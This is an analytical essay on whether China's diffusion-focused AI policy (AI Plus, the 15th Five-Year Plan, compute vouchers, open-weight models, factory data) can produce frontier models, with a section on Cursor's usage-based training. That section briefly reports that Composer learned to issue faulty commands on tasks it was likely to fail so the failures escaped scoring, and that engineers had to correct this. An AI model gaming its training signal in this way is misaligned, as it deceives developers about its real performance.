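# Does a national AI strategy built on adoption eventually produce frontier models?

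## The question and the terms it depends on

A government that wants its country to do well in artificial intelligence can pay to help companies build the most capable models in the world, or to help factories, hospitals and offices use existing ones. China's government leans heavily towards use. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described its officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. The United States has put most of its effort, and a great deal of private money, into building models. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats the two approaches as rival theories of how a country wins at AI.

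If a country gets AI into most of its factories, hospitals and offices, will its companies later build models as good as the world's best, or will they stay some months behind? The answer matters to governments that try to slow or monitor AI through the supply of chips, and to states that negotiate over safety, because both need to know who can build the strongest models and how soon.

### The terms

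Adoption is when a person or organization starts using a technology, and diffusion is the spread of that technology into everyday use across an economy. A hospital that starts using a model to read X-rays has adopted AI; once most hospitals do, AI has diffused through medicine. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), published by the American foreign policy institute FPRI, argues that many of China's most consequential AI policies aim at diffusion rather than at training the largest models. A diffusion-focused strategy is a national policy that directs its main targets and funding at the use of AI.

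Frontier capability is the ability to build models that match the most capable in the world at the time, without a long delay. The American company Anthropic had it in December 2026, when its Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of publicly available models that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses to compare releases. A country lacks frontier capability if nobody there can build such a model, even if every office runs on the world's best one, rented from a foreign company.

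*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines training as repeatedly adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using examples. Training compute is the total computation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, puts the training compute of Grok 4, from the American company xAI, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP it gives for Qwen3-Max, from China's Alibaba.

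Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model for its users, for instance when a clerk asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. JPMorganChase notes that serving millions of people over a model's lifetime can take more computation than building the model did. In a country short of chips, wide adoption therefore leaves fewer chips for training.

An open-weight model has published weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, and that a developer can never take a release back. A factory can adapt Kimi to its own production line without learning how to train Kimi's successor.

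Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for example, used outputs from its R1 model to teach smaller models to reason, and these cost less to run. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it is more useful for following the frontier than for advancing it.

Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, credit, procurement or protection. For example, the Chinese regions of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half.

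Learning by doing is the fall in cost or gain in quality that comes from accumulated production. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a research fellow at the Harvard institute, cites Tesla, which had very advanced driving software but still needed years of factory work and supplier development to produce competitive cars in volume. In that example, the company learned by making the cars; the people who drove them did not gain that knowledge. Much of the dispute is about whether a country learns to make AI by using it.

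### What a "yes" requires

Using AI in a hospital does not in itself produce a frontier model. Adoption can lead to frontier capability only if it produces something model developers need, the developers can obtain it, and their supply of it grows faster than the leader's.

Data is the benefit of adoption that people mention most. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where an AI quality-inspection system, fed by high-definition cameras on a 5G network, cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent. Each such installation produces records that no one could collect from the web and that can improve the next version of the system. Chatbots produce user feedback. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, suggests that companies with closed models, which users reach only through the developer's own service, may come to train them directly on this feedback.

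Adoption can also bring in revenue. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the broad argument that a country that reaps productivity gains sooner may be able to put them into better models and more infrastructure. How much of this money a lab receives depends on what it charges. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (fragments of words) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both had the same score on a widely used index. Luong attributes the low Chinese prices partly to customers unwilling to pay much for software. Low prices speed up adoption but reduce what a lab earns from each adopter.

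Adoption may also help less directly, because orders from adopters could give domestic chipmakers the volume they need to improve. By Chen's account, Chinese suppliers raised their share of the country's AI chip market from under 10 percent before the American export controls of 2022 to nearly 50 percent three years later. But Chen credits the controls, which convinced Chinese firms that they had to build their own technology, so the figure is weak evidence that adoption had any effect.

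Skilled people are the remaining candidate. According to FPRI, more than five hundred Chinese universities offer AI-related degree tracks, ranging from core research to applied work in medicine, law and agriculture. An expert in fitting models to crop records won't necessarily know how to run a training job across thousands of chips, so the mix of graduates matters as well as their number.

Any gains from adoption must then reach the few organisations that train frontier models, and the Chinese evidence on this is mixed. Tang Jie, a cofounder of the lab Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data remained "fragmented and scattered". China's data security law also limits the data that super-apps such as WeChat and Alipay can share with other developers. The inspection data from Guangdong suits a small vision model on the factory's own hardware, but it is unclear what a general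 language model would gain from it. Improvements to the models themselves spread more easily because most Chinese labs publish their weights. DeepSeek, for example, built one of its distilled models on Alibaba's Qwen.

The comparison with the leader's supply comes down to arithmetic. Let L be the leader's yearly supply of some input and F the follower's, and let them grow by factors of l and f a year. The two become equal after

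t = ln(L/F) / ln(f/l)

years if f is larger than l, and never if it is not. Luong cites estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, or roughly nine to one. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the growth in the cost of the leading edge at a factor of two to three and a half a year. Take the low end and suppose that the leader's spending doubles annually. A follower that triples its spending each year draws level in a little over five years, one that grows by a factor of two and a half needs nearly ten, and one that merely doubles stays at a ninth for good.

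The starting point is also uncertain. Bank of America put China's 2025 spending at up to $98 billion, which would shorten the five years to about three. The formula also assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both countries, but Luong argues that the chip shortage pushed Chinese labs towards more efficient methods. However, the leader also has users. Microsoft estimated that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans and 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese were using AI in late 2025, according to CSIS.

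Causation may also run the other way, from strong models to wide adoption. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, describes 2025 as the year China emerged as a frontier AI power and 2026 as the year it set out to turn that progress into economic change. On this account, good models came before the push for wide use. Luong leaves open whether China's approach reflects a real preference or an adjustment to scarce chips. Strong models and wide adoption in the same country are therefore not enough to show that adoption produced the models.

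### Three claims that pass for one

People who say that adoption will win the AI race can mean different things. The strongest claim is that adoption is sufficient, so a country that spreads AI widely enough will produce frontier models whatever else it lacks. A single country with very wide use, plenty of time and no competitive lab would refute this. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. The paper concludes that states starting with little can hope to control how AI runs on their territory, but not to train frontier models at the leaders' pace. If that is right, the claim is false for almost every country and could hold only for one that already has strong labs and a great many chips.

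A more modest claim is that adoption helps, but other inputs decide whether a country produces frontier models. This can be correct even if every mechanism described above is real, because the disagreement is about whether the data and money that come from use outweigh a shortfall in chips and capital. Interconnects comes close to this position when it calls the long-term trajectory of open models more a question of economics than of ability.

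The last claim is that frontier capability is not what matters. Chen says that diffusion, not model performance, is the "end game" because it determines how deeply AI enters the economy. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* makes a similar case for American policy, arguing that diffusion will drive national competitiveness in this century. Neither predicts that the country with the widest use will build the best models, and Chen calls frontier breakthroughs arguably the most important upstream variable. The claim could be true even if a strategy built on adoption never produces frontier models.

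Luong argues for a Chinese advantage in robotics, manufacturing and research that would hold even if China's leading models continue to lag. The paper's references to feedback loops and "alternative pathways to AI leadership" can easily be mistaken for a claim that adoption is sufficient to produce frontier models.

### Why "eventually" needs a date

A follower that stays some months behind the leader can be described as catching up, because it reaches each level the leader reached, or as failing to catch up, because the leader has moved on by then. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, by the semiconductor and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, traces this pattern among open-weight models. Mixtral narrowed the gap with OpenAI's GPT-4 in December 2023, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o widened it again. A year after Mixtral, DeepSeek V3 came within a point and a half of GPT-4o on a composite scale where the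 best score is 100. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that the gap "resets every release cycle". Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes the gap as strikingly stable, with open models always 6 to 18 months behind.

These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, although the best open-weight models are now Chinese. The lag also depends on how analysts calculate it. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a closed model had reached the same score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model arrives, and then it drops.

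The choice of test also matters. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The unit matters too. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November of a lag of up to nine months. A small difference in score can take many months to close, so the two reports need not conflict.

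A forecast with a date can be shown wrong, unlike one that says "eventually". Dborin's *Prediction* named 3 December 2026 as the day a frontier open-source language model would appear. The best open-weight model on that day was the three-month-old equivalent in Raschka's table, so by that measure the forecast was wrong.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development is continuous and has no finish line. For China, though, 2030 is a fair deadline to use. The government's 2017 plan set that year for becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation, and AI Plus, the adoption programme it launched in August 2025, aims for 90 percent adoption across key sectors by the same year, as Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) reports. A testable version of the question would be whether, by the end of 2030, Chinese developers match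 the best public models within a month or so of release, on both private and public tests, for several release cycles in a row.

Analysts give three main answers. The first is that wide use will give a country's labs enough data, money and skill to reach the frontier. The second is that progress depends mainly on compute and capital, so a country strong in adoption will remain a close follower as long as it is short of both. The third is that trailing the frontier matters little, because wealth and power will go to whoever uses AI best.

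All three draw on industrial history. Optimists favour the precedent of solar panels, an industry that Chinese firms came to dominate through scale of production. The lead in shipbuilding output passed from Europe to Japan, then South Korea, then China, with heavy state support along the way. Semiconductors are a counterexample, since JPMorganChase judges that Chinese manufacturers remain years behind in the most advanced processes despite heavy state investment.

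## What China's AI strategy aims at

China is the main case for judging whether adoption leads to frontier models, but if its government also supports frontier research, that research could explain a strong Chinese model. Official documents list both adoption and frontier research as aims, and analysts disagree about how much weight each carries.

### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive* summarises its headline goals, which concern research and the size of the AI industry, not how many people or firms use AI.

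The push for adoption grew out of a different policy, Internet Plus, which the government launched in 2015 to encourage businesses such as taxis and restaurants to move online. AI was the eleventh item on its list, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Officials announced AI Plus in 2024, and the State Council published the detailed programme on 26 August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and global cooperation. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the targets in full.

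| Year | 2017 plan | AI Plus (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with leading countries; core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan | |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; 400 billion yuan | |
| 2027 | | Use of smart devices and AI agents above 70%; deep integration of AI with the six fields |
| 2030 | World's primary AI innovation centre; over 1 trillion yuan | Use of smart devices and AI agents above 90%; AI economy a major source of growth |
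| 2035 | | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |

The State Council's 90 percent target is a rate for devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), which is narrower than VandeHei's description of it as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy. The State Council did not explain how officials should calculate the rate. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) noted on 1 December that China's planning agency has since reported an AI penetration rate above 80 percent in key industries. That is a different measure, so it does not show that China has already passed the 70 percent mark for 2027.

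Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* explains the programme mainly by demography. China's population peaked at about 1.41 billion in 2021 and could shrink by 100 to 200 million by 2050, while the leadership wants growth to average at least 4.5 percent a year through 2035. With fewer workers, that growth has to come from higher productivity, and even a model that tops a benchmark raises productivity only when people use it.

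But AI Plus also covers AI development. In its last part, the State Council calls for better models, more training data, domestic AI chips and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Clusters of that size matter mainly for training, since a company can serve its users from many smaller sites.

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which the legislature passed in March 2026, follows the same pattern. Martin Chorzempa, an economist quoted in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, against six in the previous plan. One chapter extends AI Plus. Another covers computing power, algorithms and data. In it, the government promises feasibility studies for very large clusters, purchases of computing services by public bodies, and exploration of "pathways towards general AI", as EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year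 Plan*, puts it. The planners also expect valuable applications to drive the "iterative upgrading" of models, which makes the idea that use improves the technology part of official policy.

Commentators have read the plan's tone on AI differently. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese business magazine, called the plan "remarkably subdued" on AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stressed its pledge of "extraordinary measures" to gain global leadership in AI and other fields. In EUCLERA's translation, the passage that promises "unconventional measures" lists integrated circuits, machine tools, instruments, basic software, materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the next section, under strategic research. The plan's most urgent language is therefore about chips and other inputs.

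Since then, policy has leaned towards adoption. In September 2026 the industry ministry published a plan to bring AI coding tools and development platforms to more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, Xinhua reported in *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). A State Council meeting in October called for innovation driven by applications, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

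### What the subsidies pay for

Provinces and cities provide much of the practical support, often through compute vouchers, which pay part of a start-up's bill for renting data-centre time to train or run a model. FPRI puts the typical value at $140,000 to $200,000, although Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has offered up to 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. About 36,000 vouchers of that size would equal $40 billion, the top of Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for the main Chinese cloud providers' AI spending in 2025. FPRI concludes that vouchers can support small, specialised models or the cost of running a service, but not the training of large general models.

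Many local governments introduced model vouchers in 2024 to help firms pay for existing AI models. A small manufacturer can use one to buy a licence or to pay for queries to a developer's servers, provided the developer has registered the model with the national internet regulator. Adoption through vouchers brings the labs income if firms choose a paid service over a free open-weight model.

Cheap electricity and public procurement mostly help chipmakers. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, notes that power discounts have reportedly gone to some data centres that use Chinese-made AI processors. The finance ministry has also proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when public buyers compare bids, so a Chinese bid of 110 yuan would count as 88 and beat a foreign bid of 100. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the Five-Year Plan was final,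 because large public contracts in effect require it.

The government also pays for places to test AI before companies buy it. Xinhua counts more than 30 of these national pilot bases. One of them, in the eastern city of Jinan, plans 20 demonstrations of AI in industrial software. The government's support for open-weight models is less direct. The State Council encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and lecturers' evaluations. Sun regards DeepSeek's free releases as a commercial decision that happens to suit the state. A lab short of computing power can give its model away and compete on efficiency.

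Competition among provinces links these instruments. Once the central government names a priority, local governments try to outbid one another with subsidies, as they did in steel, solar panels, batteries and electric cars. Zhuhai, a city near Macau, offers recent graduates a year of free housing and 70 percent off rent the next year, and plans 36,000 homes for the scheme.

This competition spreads AI quickly, but it can work against frontier training. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that local officials rushed to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether there was enough power or demand. The scattered sites now compete for the same scarce chips, while a large training run needs thousands of them working together. The industry ministry put national AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaFLOPS (2,185 × 10^18 operations a second) in June 2026,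 according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026), but that total does not show how much a single lab could use at once. The new Five-Year Plan tries to correct the problem by putting data-centre placement back under central control.

### Chan and Johnson

In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026), Kyle Chan argues that Chinese companies are racing mainly in efficiency, adoption and physical integration, in contrast to an American "race to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks.

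Efficiency means getting more out of limited chips and memory. Moonshot, for example, built a reasoning model that runs on four-bit integers, a less precise number format that takes up less memory. Labs release open-weight models to encourage adoption and charge for integration and support. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Physical integration covers robotaxis, humanoid robots and phones, including one from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate apps by itself. Chan attributes this direction partly to policies such as AI Plus and partly to the shortage of chips and money.

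This account fits the targets in AI Plus, and German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly finds that the Five-Year Plan puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. But Chan also writes that Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class models. The first of the three races is also partly a frontier race, because a lab that needs half the computation for a given result can use the computation it saves to train a stronger model.

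Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, rejects the idea that Beijing puts applications first. His *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) describes frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment as "inseparable pillars" that reinforce each other. Deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, and frontier research gives the state control over the most important technology.

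Johnson supports this with a series of documents and institutions:

- The 2017 plan, which included research on general AI models and theory.
- A 2018 session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, at which Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore the "uncharted zones" of AI.
- The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and two national ministries.
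- Beijing's 2023 measures for general AI, and similar programmes in Anhui and Shanghai.
- A June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry told officials to plan general and industry-specific large models together.
- AI Plus itself.

The institute and the city programmes are the best evidence on this list because they involve organisations and money, and the 2023 measures are the most concrete. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, from the research centre GovAI, describes a plan to subsidise and pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre. Teams training large models in the city would apparently get priority.

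The argument is weaker on AI Plus. Johnson treats the targets for devices and agents as "applied AGI", but the State Council does not use the term AGI in the programme, which Trivium China calls a glaring omission. The 2025 Politburo session on AI can also be cited for either side. Johnson quotes Xi's call to seize the advantage in AI, while the official headline in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) includes the instruction to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

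### The trouble with "general" AI

Part of this dispute is over the meaning of one Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). Heide notes that translators have translated it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The first suggests a machine with the range of a human mind, while the last can mean a system with many uses, such as an ordinary chatbot.

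The choice of translation can change how a policy reads. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to this kind of AI. Jiang and Feng translated the phrase as AGI in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, while Heide chose "general artificial intelligence". The two DigiChina contributors who discuss the phrase in the Five-Year Plan also disagree. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reads it as AGI, and Johanna Costigan, one of the forum's editors, reads it as "general-purpose AI". Costigan adds that the government's 2026 work report did not include the phrase, which suggests a long-term interest with little urgency.

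William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the distinction is overstated. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. But this finding about general usage cannot show what officials meant in 2017, before chatbots like today's existed. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which conflicts with Johnson's reading of the 2017 plan.

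The translation matters less for frontier capability than for AGI, because a lab can match the world's best models without building a human-like mind. Under either translation, Beijing's 2023 measures offered computing power to large-model teams.

### Money and founders

Neither Chan nor Johnson adds up how much the state spends on each aim, but the known instruments divide roughly by aim. Vouchers and pilot bases pay for use, procurement rules and cheap power favour domestic chips, and research institutes and city compute schemes help developers of general models. Leading companies pay for much of the largest training themselves. Sun stresses that the state makes some choices cheaper than others but does not order firms to build particular models.

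Some of the most important founders and executives want more than adoption. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said that he wants to create AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Chan mentions both men as exceptions, but they run the companies behind DeepSeek and Qwen, two of China's most influential model families, so they can decide much of what the Chinese frontier looks like.

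Officials also seem to value the strongest models for more than their use at home. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) described Xi promoting open-source AI abroad in July 2026, while regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A government that cared only about diffusion would have less reason to restrict access.

### The American comparison

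The United States government also promotes adoption. Chorzempa points out that the American AI Action Plan and China's Five-Year Plan both aim to speed up the development and spread of AI, and that both favour open-source models despite the safety risks. They differ mainly in the role of the state. The American government concentrates on removing regulatory barriers and leaves frontier development to private companies. The Chinese government sets numerical targets for AI use and intervenes heavily in chips and computing, but private companies build most of the country's best models too.

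The targets of China's AI strategy focus on diffusion. Its funding is mixed, and the balance is unknown. If Chinese labs match the best American models by 2030, adoption will be only one possible cause, alongside state-backed research, support for domestic chips and founders who wanted AGI regardless of the strategy. AI Plus cannot explain DeepSeek's R1, which came out months before it.

A Chinese failure would be easier to interpret than a success. If China reaches its adoption targets, supports its labs and chipmakers, and still trails in 2030, it will be very hard to defend the claim that wide use is enough to produce frontier capability.

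## The case that wide use of AI improves frontier models

In *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong offers an explanation of how wide use of AI could lead to better models.

The argument starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that leading American companies may run out of good public text for training language models between 2026 and 2032. Labs would then compete for data that isn't public, much of which comes only from people and machines using AI at work. China has an unmatched manufacturing base, free models to use in its factories and a government that subsidises their use. Better models make more uses worthwhile, the new uses produce more data, and that data helps train the next models.

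Luong thinks much of this cycle can run without the most advanced chips. Adapting a small model to one task takes a fraction of the computation of training a large one. Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia expect small models to do most of the routine work inside AI agents, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of large ones. If that is right, American export controls can slow China's largest training runs but cannot stop its factories from collecting data.

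### Copying and improving open models

The first loop Luong describes is digital and begins when a lab publishes a model's weights. Other developers download the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of one task. Some publish the result, so anyone, including the original lab, can study or build on it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fine-tuned one of Alibaba's small Qwen models to write captions for videos. By late 2025 this was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

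Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, according to figures that Luong collected. A month later, Qwen replaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, The Decoder reported, citing a Stanford analysis. Between 8 November and 8 December, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese. Developers also uploaded derivatives (models made from an existing one) of Chinese models at nearly twice the rate they did for American models, and by the end of the year Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives. Epoch AI's database lists 32 open Chinese models for 2022 and 337 for 2025, compared with 213 and 622 American ones.

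Downloads measure popularity, but the argument holds only if adapting models also makes the best ones better. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, using 1,981 American and Chinese models from a public leaderboard. Of these, 189 were official releases from developers, and 1,792 were existing models that other people had adapted. The researchers sorted the models by size and compared the best official release with the best adapted version on six tests covering reasoning, maths, science and instruction-following.

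The best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones in every size class. Their advantage was largest among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the model's weights) and shrank as model size increased. Some of the advantage may reflect chance, since these were the best of 1,792 attempts, and some developers may have tuned their versions to the tests. The data also end in March 2025, and the largest size class starts at 30 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Still, the smaller advantage among larger models weakens the case that many small developers will push the frontier forward.

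To study what starts the loop, Jin and colleagues also counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around four American policy changes, three of them export controls. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among developers they assigned to China and by 0.012 among those assigned to the United States. They guessed each developer's country from the time of day the developer was active, which cannot distinguish China from its neighbours. If the result holds, a shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers towards open models well before AI Plus existed.

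Sharing among the labs probably matters more for the frontier. For example, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Z.ai had adopted DeepSeek's method for cutting the computation and memory a model needs to process text. Such sharing helps labs that are all short of chips, but it depends on them publishing their methods, not on Chinese hospitals or factories using AI. American labs can read the same papers, too. DeepSeek's R1 helped to popularise the mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of a model for each word and, according to Luong, is now standard in leading models. When everyone adopts an improvement, the gap between leaders and followers may not change.

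The government may also limit the feedback that labs get from outside developers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reported in August that officials were moving towards three levels of control. Labs could publish basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. The reported talks on foreign access involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and according to Hsu they covered unreleased models. Chinese firms could still adapt these models under such rules, but foreign developers would lose access to the newest ones, and Chinese labs would lose whatever those developers might have contributed.

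### Data from factories

In the second, physical loop, a manufacturer installs a small model on a production line, uses sensors to record what the model sees and what happens next, and retrains the model on those records. Luong's main example is the Guangdong inspection system. According to a press release by Huawei, which sells 5G equipment, the system cut repairs and saved the factory using it more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. These results do not show how much the model improved from one round of data to the next, and the loop depends on that improvement.

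The Chinese government has tried for years to turn such records into a national resource. Xi Jinping called data a new factor of production in 2017, and in 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee formally added it to land, labour, capital and technology. The government issued a set of policies known as the 20 Data Measures in 2022 and created a National Data Administration in 2023. That year the finance ministry issued accounting standards that let companies record qualifying data as assets on their balance sheets. Luong describes China as the first country to set such standards. In March 2025 the government opened a national platform for registering public data, and it has since promoted the data-labelling industry and paid for large open datasets.

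The obstacles are also considerable. In 2025, after most of these measures were in place, Tang Jie of Z.ai called scattered data a leading bottleneck for Chinese models. Censors delete Chinese web pages, and some foreign data providers block Chinese internet addresses. The data security law's limits on sharing personal data mainly affect consumer apps such as WeChat and don't cover pictures of machine parts.

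Ownership is the harder problem for factories. Inspection records can reveal a manufacturer's fault rates, which gives it a good reason to keep them from competitors, and a rule that lets it count the records as an asset gives it another. The accounting standards may encourage firms to collect data without making them more willing to share it with an AI lab. Some firms do share data, including the robot makers AgiBot and Fourier, which have released open training datasets.

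### What an inspection camera can teach a model

Suppose the Guangdong line makes 10,000 parts a day and one in a thousand is faulty. The cameras capture ten faults a day, or about 3,650 a year, among more than 3.6 million pictures of good parts that look almost alike. If inspectors confirm or correct each alarm, the factory builds up a labelled set of faults that nobody else has, and it can retrain its model to miss fewer faults. After a few rounds, though, retraining helps less and less, because the same line keeps producing the same kinds of fault.

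A company that sold inspection systems to a thousand factories could pool their records and train a model that works on a new production line with little preparation. That would be valuable, and a country with more factories could do it sooner. But it would produce a better inspection model, while analysts compare frontier models on maths, reasoning, coding and long tasks on a computer. Training on pictures of scratched metal probably does little to improve any of these.

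Some workplaces produce richer records. When an engineer and an AI assistant work out why a machine has stopped, the log contains the symptoms, each attempted repair and whether the machine started again. A general model could learn from thousands of such logs how to diagnose a problem step by step, and that skill might carry over to other kinds of work. The case for adoption is much stronger for this kind of data, because it pairs reasoning with a result that someone can check. Programmers produce logs like this every day, and Cursor, an American company, has published the results of training models on them.

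### The Cursor experiments

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. According to Quartz (2026), SpaceX agreed to buy the company for $60 billion in 2026. SpaceX has since renamed the product Grok Build (Smith, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, December 2026). Cursor's models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

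The simplest experiment involved Tab, Cursor's model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Cursor released a version, recorded which suggestions users accepted, trained on the results and released the next version. Each round took one and a half to two hours to roll out and collect data. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If programmers typed as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly learned when not to make one.

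Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into scores, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the outcomes, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell 10.3 percent.

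These gains are modest, but they are the clearest evidence here that usage data can improve an already strong model, because the comparison involved real users and a controlled change. The training also went wrong in two ways. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued a faulty command, so the model learned to issue faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Engineers had to find and correct both behaviors, so improving a model this way requires skilled staff as well as users.

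Composer 2, released in March 2026, improved far more. Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated copies of its own editor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the two models on three tests, each run in Cursor's software.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain in points |
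|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 8.6 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 also beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2, and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 63.9. But Cursor built that test from its own engineers' sessions, which resemble the tasks Composer 2 was trained on. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 with its own setup, and Composer 2's gain over that figure is very small. The improvement was therefore large on work like Cursor's and smaller, or doubtful, elsewhere.

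It is also unclear how much of the 25 points came from users' data. Cursor chose its training tasks to reflect what programmers most often ask for, which it could know only because it had many customers. But the extra code and the reinforcement learning in simulated sessions also needed a great deal of computation, and the report does not separate their effects.

Afterwards Cursor wanted more computing power. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor was training a model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten to twenty times as much computation as its earlier models. In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5. Cursor said the training data included trillions of tokens recording how users worked with code and software tools. The training ran on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. Quartz described the project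 as an exchange of data and computing power between the two firms.

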